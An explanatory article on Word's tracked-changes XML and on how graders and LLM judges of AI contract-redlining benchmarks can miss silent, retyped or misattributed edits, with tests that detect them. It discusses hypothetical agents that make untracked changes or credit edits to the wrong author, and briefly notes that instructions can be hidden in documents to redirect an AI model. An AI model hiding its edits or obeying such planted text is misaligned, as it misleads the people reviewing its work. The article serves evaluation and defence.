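# Grading redlines, tracked changes and comments in Word documents

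## What is a redline, and what does a Word file record?

A redline is a document that shows proposed insertions and deletions against an earlier version of the same text. Lawyers exchange redlines when they negotiate contracts, and editors mark up manuscripts in a similar way. Most of this work happens in Microsoft Word, whose Track Changes feature stores each insertion, deletion, move or formatting change as a tracked change, which is a proposal with an author and a date. Whoever receives the file can accept the proposal, reject it or answer it with a comment. During 2026 several AI companies released tools that produce Word files with tracked changes on request. Grading their output is awkward because a bad set of proposals can still lead to good final text.

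### How a marked-up draft travels

Contract negotiators work in turns. One side drafts, the other side (the counterparty) marks up the draft and returns it, and they keep exchanging the file until neither has more changes to make. *Deal Lingo*, a lawyer's glossary of negotiating terms, describes a redline as one turn formatted to show its changes from the previous one, and compares it to a programmer's diff, a list of the differences between two versions of a program.

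Each tracked change is a separate request, so each needs its own answer. Suppose a customer returns a supplier's service agreement with nine tracked changes. The supplier may accept later payment, refuse to raise its liability cap, and be unsure what a new sentence about data storage means. Its lawyer clicks Accept on the payment term and Reject on the cap, attaches a question to the data sentence, and sends the file back. If the customer had sent a clean new version instead, the lawyer would have had to find the nine differences and retype the old wording for each change the supplier refused. An author reviewing a copy-edited chapter works the same way, accepting the comma changes and stopping at the sentence whose meaning has shifted.

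A redline needs real tracked changes, not just red and green text. Vaquill's *Real Word Redlines, Not a Diff View*, an engineering post from a legal software company, suggests a quick test for this, which is to open the file in Word, click on a struck-out word and press Reject. If the deletion is a tracked change, the old wording comes back. If a program only coloured the word and drew a line through it, nothing happens, and the lawyer has to make the change by hand.

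Once someone accepts or rejects a tracked change, Word discards the record of it. In Adams Drafting's *Document-Comparison Etiquette*, a reader complains by letter of counterparties who accept some of the reader's tracked changes, reject others, and add their own. The returned file shows the new edits but no trace of the rejections, so the markup is misleading. One defence is to ignore the sender's markup and use Word's Compare function, which marks the differences between the prior draft and the new one in a separate document. In *Word Redline* (2021), a lawyer reports doing this for nearly every turn a counterparty sends, even when the counterparty has supplied its own redline.

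In a November 2022 poll by Contract Nerds, a blog for contract professionals, 79 percent of lawyers and contract professionals said they learned redlining on the job, according to ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel. People get angry when others break redlining conventions, but the conventions are habits of the trade more than a written standard that a grader could look up.

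Many organisations give their negotiators a playbook, a set of written instructions on which contract terms to prefer, accept, refuse or refer to someone senior. Suppose Ruth Hadley, a customer's lawyer, receives a draft from Paul Wexler, the supplier's lawyer. One clause reads, "Customer shall pay each invoice within thirty (30) days of receipt." Hadley's playbook specifies sixty days, so she has to change "thirty (30)" to "sixty (60)", which she can do in several ways.

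### Inside the .docx file

A .docx file is a zip archive. Renaming it to end in .zip and opening it reveals folders of XML files, which are plain text with tags that mark what each piece of content is. The main text is in document.xml, while comments and settings have their own files. Ecma International publishes the format, Office Open XML, as ECMA-376, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes it as ISO/IEC 29500. Any software maker can implement it freely (Ngo, 2008, *Office Open XML Overview*), so programs other than Word can write tracked changes too.

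The layers are simple. In the scheme that Microsoft's *Accept all revisions in a word processing document* sets out, the body of a document holds paragraphs (`w:p`), a paragraph holds runs (`w:r`), which are stretches of text with the same formatting, and a run holds the text itself (`w:t`). Wexler's clause is one paragraph with one run in it. If Hadley turns tracking on and replaces the two words, Word splits the run and stores something like this:

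```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Customer shall pay each invoice within </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del w:id="1" w:author="Ruth Hadley" w:date="2026-11-02T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>thirty (30)</w:delText></w:r>
  </w:del>
  <w:ins w:id="2" w:author="Ruth Hadley" w:date="2026-11-02T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:t>sixty (60)</w:t></w:r>
  </w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> days of receipt.</w:t></w:r>
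</w:p>
```

When someone replaces text with tracked changes on, Word keeps the old words in a `w:del` element and puts the new words beside them in a `w:ins` element. Each element has an identifier, an author and a date. Word has no single element for a replacement, so it stores what a lawyer thinks of as one edit as a deletion next to an insertion. A recipient who accepts the insertion but rejects the deletion ends up with a clause that reads "within thirty (30) sixty (60) days".

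Software that writes these files without Word has to put deleted text in a `w:delText` element. According to Vaquill, if a program leaves it in the ordinary `w:t` element, Word drops the deletion without an error message. The author of a change is stored as plain text, which Word fills in from the user's name. A script can put anything there, and Vaquill's export writes the name of its product.

Moves and formatting changes have their own elements. Word marks a moved passage with `w:moveFrom` at its old place and `w:moveTo` at its new one. For a formatting change, Word applies the new formatting and records the old settings so that a later reader can restore them. Microsoft reproduces an example from the standard in which a user named Samantha Smith centres a paragraph. The paragraph's properties now include centring and a `w:pPrChange` element. That element carries her name and the date,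 and contains the complete earlier set of properties, which is empty in this case.

White (2009), in *Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents*, written when he worked at Microsoft, counted more than 40 elements that a program must handle to accept every revision in a file, including separate elements for table rows, table cells, numbering and the control characters of equations. Word 2007, the version White described, did not record merging, inserting or deleting table cells even with tracking on, and it displayed a message saying so. The standard included markup for deleted and merged cells, but to get it into a file White had to make the change in a copy and run Compare.

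Comments work differently, because a comment changes nothing in the text. Suppose Hadley wants to explain her edit. Word puts her words in a separate file in the package, comments.xml, and leaves only markers in the main document:

```xml
<!-- in document.xml, around the inserted words -->
<w:commentRangeStart w:id="0"/>
  ... sixty (60) ...
<w:commentRangeEnd w:id="0"/>
<w:r><w:commentReference w:id="0"/></w:r>

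<!-- in comments.xml -->
<w:comment w:id="0" w:author="Ruth Hadley" w:date="2026-11-02T10:16:00Z">
  <w:p><w:r><w:t>Sixty days is our standard payment term.</w:t></w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>
```

The text between the start and end markers is the comment anchor, and the matching identifier links it to the comment's text. A program that reads only document.xml can show that someone commented on "sixty (60)" but cannot show what the comment said.

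### Accept-all and reject-all text

Every marked-up file contains at least two plain texts. Accepting every tracked change produces the accept-all text, and rejecting every one produces the reject-all text. For Hadley's edit, the accept-all text gives sixty days and the reject-all text gives thirty.

White reduces most of the work of accepting changes to two operations. A program either removes an element with everything in it, as with `w:del`, or collapses it, discarding the wrapper and keeping the contents, as with `w:ins`. For moved text, the program removes the copy at the old place and keeps the copy at the new one. It also removes the records of earlier formatting, which are no longer needed. To reject changes, the program removes the contents of `w:ins`, collapses `w:del`, turns `w:delText` back into ordinary text and restores the old formatting.

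Some changes take more work to accept. When an editor deletes the mark at the end of a paragraph, that paragraph should merge with the next one. White's program therefore joins any run of consecutive paragraphs with deleted marks to the paragraph that follows, and gives the result that last paragraph's properties. The standard defines the format but, as White notes, leaves developers to infer the behaviour, so two programs can produce different results for "accept all".

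Microsoft's sample code shows how easily that happens. It is meant to accept all revisions by one named author, but it handles only changed paragraph properties, deletions and insertions, and skips tracked moves and changes to the formatting of individual words. Where an editor has deleted a paragraph mark, the code removes the record of the deletion but leaves the two paragraphs separate, as you would expect if the change had been rejected. None of this matters for a two-word edit inside a sentence, but anyone who relies on an accept-all text of an agreement with moved clauses and edited tables should know which program produced it.

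The reject-all text is exactly what Wexler sent if his draft arrived with no tracked changes and Hadley tracked all of her edits. But if his draft already contained his own tracked changes, rejecting everything reverses those too and produces an earlier version that the two sides may never have exchanged.

### Four files with the same final text

Hadley could send Wexler any of four files, all of which end with the customer paying within sixty days.

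| File | Markup Wexler sees | Author shown | Accept-all text | Reject-all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two words replaced, tracking on | "thirty (30)" struck out, "sixty (60)" inserted | Ruth Hadley | sixty days | thirty days |
| (b) Whole sentence deleted and retyped, tracking on | eleven words struck out, eleven inserted | Ruth Hadley | sixty days | thirty days |
| (c) Two words replaced silently | none | none | sixty days | sixty days |
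| (d) Two words replaced, tracked under the counterparty's name | "thirty (30)" struck out, "sixty (60)" inserted | Paul Wexler | sixty days | thirty days |

A professional would send file (a), normally with a comment like the one above. Wexler can immediately see what Hadley wants, who is asking and why, and he can answer with one decision.

File (b) shows the change but is tedious to review. Wexler has to compare two eleven-word sentences to find that only the number differs, and he has to do it carefully because a word such as "receipt" is easily lost in retyping. In a 200-word indemnity clause, the same habit would take up several minutes and some of his goodwill. Nada Alnajafi, the in-house lawyer who founded Contract Nerds, lists "unnecessary markups" alongside hidden changes among the causes of what the trade calls redline rage, in a passage from her book quoted in ACC Docket's *Avoid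 These 4 Rage-Inducing Redline Faux Pas for More Efficient Contract Negotiations*. Retyping also makes it harder to accept only part of an edit. If Hadley had changed something else in the clause, Wexler could not accept the sixty days and reject the rest without retyping part of it himself. A surgical edit changes only the words needed to achieve its purpose, and lawyers expect one wherever most of the old sentence is kept.

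File (c) contains a silent edit, a change that nobody recorded as a tracked change. In the XML the clause is a plain paragraph that reads "sixty days", just as original text would. The effect is worse if the rest of the draft is full of tracked changes, because Wexler will assume that the markup is complete. Mondaq's *10 tips for effectively redlining commercial contracts during negotiations* tells negotiators never to make a change that the other party cannot see tracked, and lawyers who do so can also face professional consequences. Under the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 2013-189* (2013), a lawyer who did nothing to induce an apparent error in opposing counsel's drafting need not point it out. But the draft opinion that the bar circulated for comment, *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, treats it as a breach of duty for lawyers to keep quiet about a material change of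 their own if they made it in a way that amounts to deceit, active concealment or fraud. Doubling a payment period is probably material. A lawyer who forgot to switch tracking on produces the same file as one who meant to cheat, so Wexler cannot tell which he is dealing with.

The markup in file (d) is minimal and visible, but the change carries the wrong author's name, so it presents the customer's request as the supplier's own proposal. Wexler may skip it because he assumes a colleague on his side made the edit, or he may accept all of his own side's changes in bulk before dealing with Hadley's. Microsoft's sample code does this kind of bulk acceptance by taking a file and an author's name and accepting the edits under that name. A script will misattribute a change by accident if it copies the author's name from a tracked change already in the document so that its output has the right form.

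Grading can easily miss the differences among these files. People who evaluate AI agents on work like this usually write a rubric, a list of mostly pass-or-fail criteria. They often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the work meets each criterion. All four files meet a criterion such as "the payment period is sixty days". If the grading software converted each file to plain final text before the judge read it, the judge could not tell the files apart, even if a criterion depended on the differences.

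### The Word tools of 2026

Until 2026, an AI system asked to review a contract mostly returned a list of suggestions or a rewritten clause to paste in. That changed within a few weeks in April. On April 8, Microsoft announced new features in its AI assistant, Copilot, for legal, finance and compliance staff (Hendrich, 2026, *Copilot in Word*). Copilot could now track its changes word by word and manage comments, at first only for Windows users in a beta programme (The Decoder, *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments*). A Microsoft notice to administrators (2026) scheduled the general release on Windows and Mac for June and early July.

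Anthropic released Claude for Word, an add-in, in public beta on April 10, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Claude for Word and How It Changes Document Work*. In its tracked changes mode, every edit appears as a revision the user can accept or reject. It can also go through comment threads one at a time, editing the text each is anchored to and replying with a note of what it did. Anthropic's help page for the beta, *Use Claude for Word*, advised against sending the add-in's output to a counterparty without human review. It also warned that someone could hide instructions to the model in a document's text, comments or tracked changes, and told users not to use the add-in on files from untrusted outside sources, including counterparty files. That advice is in tension with a feature listed on the same page, summarising a counterparty's redlines.

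Microsoft's more specialised product, Legal Agent, followed on April 30. *Word: Legal Agent in Frontier* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a fixed algorithm that uses the document's structure to place edits, instead of relying on the language model to write every revision. The agent keeps a counterparty's earlier tracked changes separate from its own proposals. It can also review a whole contract against a playbook, after converting the playbook into rules that the user can correct. The user sees each proposal in a side panel before it enters the document. According to Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)*, pressing Accept in that panel only inserts the edit as a tracked change, which the counterparty can still accept or reject. A separate button adds a comment explaining the edit.

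By October 15 Microsoft had built the agent into a generally available product, Copilot for Legal. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted it as the fourth legal offering from a major AI company in five months, after Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's. Microsoft told him that in six months of early access more than 1,800 users had generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. The average was roughly 55 edits per user, which suggests that a good deal of the use was experimental. The share kept measures what users were willing to put in a draft, not whether the edits were correct or whether any counterparty agreed to them. Microsoft also reported internal scores of more than 90 percent for fluency, 95 percent for conciseness and 85 percent for relevance, but no result on an independent legal benchmark.

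An agent does not need an add-in to produce a redline. Anthropic's *contract redlining and negotiation* guide advises users to ask explicitly for a Word document with tracked changes and margin comments if Claude has only summarised its edits. Claude can produce this document by writing a script that inserts the changes and comments into the file. The script supplies the author's name and the date, and determines whether a replaced number appears as two struck-out words, a retyped sentence or no markup at all.

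## What does a grader miss if it reads only the final text?

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, released a benchmark with redline criteria that its judges could not properly check. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks that each ask an agent for a piece of legal work. An LLM judge checks the resulting files against a rubric.

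The evaluation company Vals AI found the fault while running the benchmark on tasks that Harvey keeps private. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the code that read submitted Word files did not preserve tracked changes, so the judges could not see which text an agent had inserted or deleted. Turning a marked-up document into plain final text like this is called flattening. If Hadley's redline had been submitted, a judge asked whether she had struck out thirty days and inserted sixty would have seen an unmarked clause with sixty in it.

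Vals kept the rubric but changed the document reader so that judges see inserted and deleted text, and the fix is now part of Harvey's own code. Judges had also been unable to see comments. The updates that Vals took from Harvey for version 1.1 of its leaderboard include "Word comments visible to judges" and a new version of pandoc, a free program that converts documents between formats. By default, pandoc accepts every tracked change in a Word file and drops every comment, which would explain both problems if Harvey's code used it to read the submissions.

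Vals gives no scores from before and after the fix. Comparing its old leaderboard with version 1.1 would not isolate the effect, because Vals also changed many other things and reran every model. It is hard even to guess whether the error raised or lowered scores. If a criterion requires the agent to delete an automatic renewal clause as a tracked change, a strict judge would fail every agent, including those that did it properly, because the final text does not show the deletion. A lenient judge would pass every agent whose final text lacks the clause, including one that removed it without tracking the change.

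The strict judge does more harm on this benchmark because Harvey uses all-pass scoring, which counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion in the rubric. A single criterion that the judge cannot check can make the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that were unsolvable, for whatever reason, from the 120 private tasks. If each belonged to a different task, 14 percent of the tasks had been impossible to pass.

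Other versions of the benchmark do not automatically get the fix. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes an independent reimplementation with its own agent software and judge prompts, and a single judge. It does not mention how tracked changes reach that judge.

### Ways to read a Word file

Plain-text extraction is the simplest route, but it can drop revised text entirely instead of flattening it. Many Python programs read Word files with a library called python-docx. An older release, shown in python-docx's *Source code for docx.text.paragraph*, builds a paragraph's text by joining the runs directly inside the paragraph. Word stores inserted and deleted runs one level down, inside `w:ins` and `w:del`, so the library skips both. Hadley's clause comes out as "Customer shall pay each invoice within  days of receipt", with no number. The current version, according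 to python-docx's *Text-related objects*, adds the text of hyperlinks but still has no object for a tracked change. Users have been asking for one since December 2016. Vaquill's *How to Write Real Word Tracked Changes in Python* (2026) reports that the request was still open in July 2026, along with two unmerged attempts to meet it.

A program that instead collects every `w:t` element, wherever it appears, gets the inserted words but misses the deleted ones, which Word keeps in `w:delText`. For a simple edit like Hadley's, the result is the accept-all text. The python-docx add-on docx-revisions can produce both the original and the accepted text. A grader can compare the two to find what changed, but not who changed it or how.

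Conversion to markdown, a plain-text format with light markup, is popular because language models read it easily. What survives depends on one setting. Pandoc's *3.2 Reader options* lists three values for it. With `accept`, the default, pandoc applies all insertions and deletions, and with `reject` it ignores them. Both settings discard comments. With `all`, it keeps insertions, deletions and comments, and labels each with its author and time. Hadley's edit then looks like this:

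```
Customer shall pay each invoice within [thirty (30)]{.deletion
author="Ruth Hadley" date="2026-11-02T10:15:00Z"}[sixty (60)]{.insertion
author="Ruth Hadley" date="2026-11-02T10:15:00Z"} days of receipt.
```

Pandoc also marks inserted and deleted paragraph breaks, which matter when an editor merges two clauses. Comments appear in the text where their anchors begin. An example on Hackage, a repository of Haskell software, shows a comment and its reply, each with its own author and date. Pandoc's description of the setting doesn't cover tracked formatting changes, so it's worth checking whether Pandoc keeps them before building a grader that needs them.

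Rendering the file as a PDF or an image shows the judge roughly what a lawyer would see, but some converters leave out the markup. In a post on Adobe's forum, *Converting docx is not showing tracked changes when create pdf via api* (2025), a user reported that Adobe's free online converter showed the tracked changes in a file while Adobe's API left them out. A benchmark that switched from the online converter to the API could lose the tracked changes without any error message.

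A PDF that shows tracked changes still loses the Word file's `w:ins` and `w:del` elements, so a deletion becomes ordinary text with a line through it. Software that extracts the text and ignores the lines gets "within thirty (30) sixty (60) days", which looks like a drafting mistake. Harvey warns customers that PDFs made from Word files with tracked changes can give poorer results when its software analyses redlines.

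A rendering mostly hides who made each change, too. Word gives each reviewer a colour, but if a file has only one reviewer, the colour doesn't show whether it was Hadley or Wexler. A grader looking at a picture of the page also can't tell a real tracked change from ordinary text formatted in red with a strikethrough. A smaller problem is that the page count can be wrong. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, tells its grader to count a Word file's pages by converting it with the free office program LibreOffice. LibreOffice may need slightly more pages than Word for the same content, so a document one page over the limit still gets a borderline pass.

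The raw XML contains everything in the file, if the grader opens comments.xml as well as the main document. But it is long and hard to read, and it shows what an agent wrote, which may differ from how Word handles it. A judge reading the XML would give credit for a deletion whose words were left in `w:t`, even though Word drops that deletion and no recipient will see it.

The remaining option is to inspect the document through Word itself, which lets other programs read it as a set of objects, including paragraphs, comments and revisions. Each revision has a type, an author and a date. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these objects to check 642 editing tasks, ranging from bold text to charts. In one example, similar to the fake redline, an agent was asked for a bulleted list and typed a bullet character at the start of each line. The result looks right in a screenshot, but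 the document contains no Word list. The evaluator also detects files that Word cannot open, some of which a text extractor might read without an error.

The evaluator needs Windows and a copy of Word, but many graders run in Linux containers that have neither. The information Word reports can also be incomplete. In some of the picture tasks, Park and colleagues found that Word reported the requested effect even though the saved file lacked an image layer that Word normally writes for it. Their evaluator therefore also reads the saved XML for some commands.

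### The four payment files

The table shows the result of each route for Hadley's four possible files: (a) the tracked two-word edit, (b) the retyped sentence, (c) the silent edit and (d) the edit under Wexler's name. In every case, the grader receives only the returned file.

| Route | Insertions and deletions | Author and date | Comments | Files that look different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| python-docx paragraph text | both missing | missing | missing | (b) and (c); (a) and (d) look the same |
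| Pandoc, default setting | accepted | missing | missing | none |
| Accept-all and reject-all text together | show up as a difference | missing | missing | (c) only |
| Pandoc, `all` setting | labelled | kept | kept | all four |
| PDF or image, markup hidden | accepted | missing | missing | none |
| PDF or image, markup shown | underlined or struck out | colour, sometimes a name | in the margin, if the converter prints them | (b) and (c); (a) and (d) only if names are printed |
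| Raw XML | labelled | kept | kept, in a separate file | all four |
| Word's object model | listed one by one | kept | kept | all four |

The result in the first row is worse if the grader reads the files through python-docx. File (a) then has a gap where the number should be, file (b) is an empty paragraph, and only file (c) has a clause that gives sixty days. That grader would fail the proper redline on the simplest criterion in the rubric and pass the silent edit.

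Even the routes that tell all four files apart need some outside information. The grader also needs Wexler's draft to catch the silent edit in (c), and it can catch the wrong name in (d) only if it knows that the edit should carry Hadley's name.

### What other benchmarks show their judges

The law firm Crosby and the AI data company micro1 announced RedlineBench, a benchmark of contract negotiation, in June 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026). Its negotiations run for four turns, and from the second turn on the agent receives a contract that already contains the other side's redlines. Accept-all text would be especially misleading here, because it includes any sentence the counterparty inserted, whether the agent accepted that sentence or never considered it.

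To avoid this, micro1 converts each returned .docx file into markdown "tied to the model's document edits". Three LLM judges read the markdown and decide each criterion by majority vote. micro1 measures style, such as the length of an agent's edits, directly from the .docx files without a judge. Its write-up doesn't include the conversion script or a sample of the markdown, so readers can't tell whether the judges see who made each change, or how the markdown distinguishes the agent's edits from those already in the document.

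OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, *GDPval* (2025), leaves more to chance. Its automated grader is a language model working in a container with Python and many packages. Several can open a Word file, including python-docx, LibreOffice and pypandoc, which runs pandoc from Python. The appendix on the grader lists the packages but gives no rule for choosing among them and does not mention tracked changes. If the grader uses python-docx, it may lose both the old and the new wording of an edit. If it uses pypandoc with the default settings, it gets the text with all changes accepted and no comments. Two runs could therefore read different text from the same redline. OpenAI presents the automated grader as a proxy for its human experts, not a full substitute.

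*WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, describes a judge for a related benchmark, GDPval-AA, that receives both extracted text and rendered images. The judge is instructed to trust the visible version when the two conflict. This is sensible for a slide deck with overlapping text, but it could backfire for a redline. If the converter hides the markup and the extraction preserves it, the judge would be following its instructions by trusting the images that lack the markup.

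*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. Its judge receives the task, the agent's output, one criterion and a log of what the agent's actions changed. Reducto, a commercial service, extracts the contents of any files. It can return tracked changes and comments but omits both by default, and the paper does not mention whether the option was on. This matters little for the benchmark, because only 2 of its 480 tasks require the agent to edit an existing document. Anyone who reused the setup for contract review would need to check whether the option was on.

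### What it costs to show the markup

Markup makes the judge's input longer. The accept-all version of Hadley's clause has 66 characters. Pandoc's version with `all` has 202, and the simplified XML has nearly 400 before Word adds any formatting to the runs.

Over a whole contract the increase is much smaller, since most sentences have no edits. Reducto's *Pull every redline from a contract* uses a 165-page sample with 191 deletions, 270 insertions and 94 replacements. If each replacement counts as one deletion and one insertion, pandoc would have to label 649 passages. At about 62 characters per label, as in Hadley's clause, the labels would add some 40,000 characters, or roughly 8 percent, to a contract that probably has around half a million. The deleted words would add more. Shorter labels, such as Reducto's underline tags for insertions and strikethrough tags for deletions, would reduce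 the increase, and a grader could also leave out the dates if no criterion depends on them.

More seriously, a judge may confuse deleted text with live text. A judge asked whether the contract still allows payment after thirty days will find "thirty (30)" in the marked-up version and has to notice that it is marked as deleted. That is easy in a single clause but harder in an indemnity that both sides have rewritten over three turns, where one has deleted parts of the other's insertions. Neither Vals nor micro1 reports how often its judges make this mistake.

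The nearest evidence comes from Harvey's Word add-in. Harvey reported that when it built document-wide editing for the add-in, its automated tests showed a clear improvement on requests that referred to redlines in the input, with no regression on its earlier test set. Harvey published no figures with that statement, and the model was editing contracts, not grading them, but the result gives some reason to think that a model can read markup without getting worse at other tasks.

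A grader can also avoid much of the confusion by giving the judge only the text each criterion requires. To check that "the payment period is sixty days", the judge needs only the accept-all text, which contains no deleted words to misread. To check that "the agent replaced only the number", the judge needs the marked-up clause and perhaps the clauses on either side, but not the other 160 pages.

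## How can a grader check that every change was tracked and credited to the right author?

A grader can find silent edits without asking a language model anything, as long as it has both the file the agent received and the file it returned. It rejects every tracked change in each file and compares the two texts:

```
reject_all(output) = reject_all(input)
```

If the text differs from the original after the grader rejects every tracked change, the agent changed some wording without tracking it. Hadley's files (a) and (b) both return to thirty days, so they pass. File (c) still has sixty days, so it fails. File (d) passes because rejecting a change undoes it regardless of which author is credited.

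An agent that returns the draft untouched also passes this test, so the grader needs a second check that the text with all changes accepted contains the edits the task asked for.

### When the draft already has tracked changes

From the second turn of a negotiation on, most drafts contain the other side's markup. Suppose Wexler has added the tracked sentence "Late payments bear interest at two percent (2%) per month," and Hadley wants one percent. If her agent types over the rate inside Wexler's insertion, the file credits the new rate to Wexler, who never offered it. The file still passes the basic test, because rejecting every change removes the whole sentence from both files, whatever rate it gives.

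The harder version of the test undoes only what the agent added:

```
undo(output, new revisions) = input, with its old markup intact
```

The grader lists the revisions in the input and output files, rejects the new ones in the output, and compares what remains with the input, including who inserted or deleted each word. A revision is new if the input has no revision with the same text, author and date. The grader shouldn't identify the agent's revisions by author name alone, since the name may be wrong. It also can't rely on the revision identifiers, because Word may renumber them when it saves a file.

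Applied to the four payment files, the two tests and a check of the names give these results:

| File | Basic test | Layered test | Name on the new revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Tracked two-word edit | pass | pass | Ruth Hadley, correct |
| (b) Tracked, whole sentence retyped | pass | pass | Ruth Hadley, correct |
| (c) Silent edit | fail | fail | no new revisions |
| (d) Tracked under Wexler's name | pass | pass | Paul Wexler, wrong |

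The proper way to change Wexler's rate is to put Hadley's deletion inside his insertion and her new words next to it:

```xml
<w:ins w:id="11" w:author="Paul Wexler" w:date="2026-10-30T16:40:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Late payments bear interest at </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del w:id="21" w:author="Ruth Hadley" w:date="2026-11-02T10:20:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>two percent (2%)</w:delText></w:r>
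  </w:del>
</w:ins>
<w:ins w:id="22" w:author="Ruth Hadley" w:date="2026-11-02T10:20:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t>one percent (1%)</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
<w:ins w:id="12" w:author="Paul Wexler" w:date="2026-10-30T16:40:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> per month.</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
```

Wexler's single insertion is now in two pieces. A grader that compares elements one by one would report that the agent had tampered with it. To avoid this, the grader can label each character as plain, inserted or deleted, with the author and date, and compare the two sequences of labelled characters.

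Tessl's *gyan/pptx*, a package of instructions and code for AI agents, includes a Python validator for redlines. The validator removes one named author's insertions and deletions from both files and compares the remaining text. It ignores other authors' deleted words and treats their insertions as ordinary text, so it doesn't check whether their markup is still there.

The next table compares the methods on Wexler's interest sentence. In every row, the agent also tracks the payment edit under Hadley's name.

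| What the agent does to the sentence | Basic test | Tessl's script | Layered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes the rate and inserts a new one, both tracked as Hadley | pass | pass | pass |
| Types over the rate inside Wexler's insertion | pass | fail | fail |
| Accepts the sentence, making it plain text | fail | pass | fail |
| Rejects the sentence, so that it disappears | pass | fail | fail |
| Replaces Wexler's name on it with Hadley's | pass | fail | fail |

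If the script finds no insertion or deletion by the named author, it also reports a pass without comparing the texts. When run with Hadley's name, it wrongly passes both the untracked edit in file (c) and the misattributed edit in file (d).

Anthropic's *Docx*, a set of instructions for Claude's work on Word files, tells Claude to run a similar check after redlining. It warns that untracked changes are easy to make by accident and "invisible in the accepted view". Claude gives the check the name it redlined under, so a pass shows that the edits are consistent with that name, but the name itself could still be wrong.

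### Whose name is on the change?

Wexler can tell who proposed an edit only from its label, and a program can put any name there, as Vaquill's export shows. A grader also has the input, so it can attribute every new revision to the agent and check that each one is labeled with the name the agent should have used.

The task has to specify which author name the agent should use, because "Ruth Hadley", "Customer's counsel" and "Claude" are all reasonable for an agent working for Hadley. If it doesn't, the grader can fairly accept any single name that doesn't belong to someone already in the file.

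A grader can do most of this check with a script that Nous Research describes for its Hermes agent, which lists every insertion and deletion with its author, date and affected text. The date is worth checking too, because a new revision should date from the agent's run, give or take a day for time zones. If the date exactly matches that of one of Wexler's old changes, the agent's code probably copied his element and kept its attributes.

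Nested changes have two authors. In the interest example, Wexler inserted "two percent (2%)" and Hadley deleted it, and the file should record both changes. A grader that reads only the outer element would credit Hadley's deletion to Wexler. To restore words that Wexler deleted, the agent should, according to Tessl's script, leave his deletion in place and add the words again after it, as a new insertion under the agent's name.

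When someone accepts or rejects another author's change, Word discards the record, so the file doesn't show who made the decision. The layered test flags these decisions, which is correct unless the task called for them. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes an agent that had to resolve two editors' tracked changes in a news article. With a tool that handles changes by identifier, the agent accepted eight and rejected six in one call, and six remained. Without the tool, it rebuilt the insertion and deletion elements by hand over a dozen calls, and at one point produced a comments file that wouldn't parse.

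A grader can handle such a task by making the requested decisions in its own copy of the input first:

```
undo(output, new revisions) = input, with the requested decisions applied
```

An agent that accepts a ninth change then fails, as does one that resolves a change it should have left open.

Grading is less clear-cut when an author revises her own earlier proposal. If Hadley proposed sixty days last turn and now wants ninety, Word lets her type over her pending insertion without recording the replacement. Tessl's script removes all of her changes from both files, so it doesn't detect the edit. The layered test reports a difference, although a careful lawyer working in Word could have produced the same file. A benchmark with several turns should specify whether agents should edit their old proposals directly.

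Some files don't show who made each revision. Word can remove personal information when it saves a file, and every revision is then attributed to "Author" and may have no date. The grader can still find the new revisions by comparing the files, but has to use their position in the text to tell identical undated changes apart. If Wexler's draft arrived with names and the agent's version has none, the agent has altered his markup and should fail the layered test.

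### The switch and the revision count

The Track Changes setting saved in a Word file doesn't show whether every edit was tracked, because it only tells Word how to handle edits made from then on. Someone can turn tracking off, change a number and turn tracking back on. A script that edits the XML directly can ignore the setting altogether, so file (c) could have tracking on and file (a) could have it off. Some editing tools also let the agent choose whether to track each edit. Glama's *docx-mcp* lists an editing tool with a `tracked=False` option, so a single untracked call among forty tracked ones would leave a silent edit in a heavily marked-up contract.

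Counting revisions doesn't help much either. Files (a), (b) and (d) each contain one deletion and one insertion, and an untracked edit adds nothing to the count. A count of zero is informative if the task required changes, but a count of eighty doesn't rule out another change that the agent didn't track.

### False alarms and missed edits

The comparison depends on what the grader treats as text. These are the usual sources of trouble:

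| Source | What goes wrong | What the grader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Split runs | Word breaks a sentence into runs at spell-check markers and revision identifiers, so identical sentences have different XML | Join the runs before comparing |
| Automatic numbering | Word calculates clause numbers, so one new clause changes every later number in a PDF; a text comparison misses a changed numbering setting | Compare text and numbering settings separately |
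| Updated fields | A contents list or cross-reference stores its last result as text, which a program may refresh on saving | Compare the field's instruction, and report changed results separately |
| Quotation marks | A script turns curly marks into straight ones throughout | Ignore the difference when looking for changed wording, but count it |
| Tables | A grader that reads only body paragraphs misses a new price in a fee schedule | Read every cell, including nested tables |
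| Headers, footers and footnotes | They have their own files, which a check of document.xml never opens | Run the test on each file |
| Formatting | The words match, but the agent has hidden a sentence or struck it out | Compare formatting as well as text |

A grader should count the changed quotation marks because a counterparty who runs Compare could see hundreds of small differences. These don't change the deal, but they make the draft much harder to review.

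Tessl's script handles split runs and tables well, but misses untracked edits in headers and footnotes because it opens only document.xml. It also flags some correctly tracked changes. If an agent splits a clause in two and tracks the new paragraph mark, the script removes the mark's record but doesn't rejoin the paragraphs, so it reports a difference. A properly tracked move also fails because the script doesn't undo moves, which leaves the passage in its new place.

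According to Anthropic, neither Pandoc's accept setting nor Microsoft's sample code merges paragraphs. A deleted list item can therefore leave an empty bullet that Word would remove, and a grader might mistake it for the agent's error.

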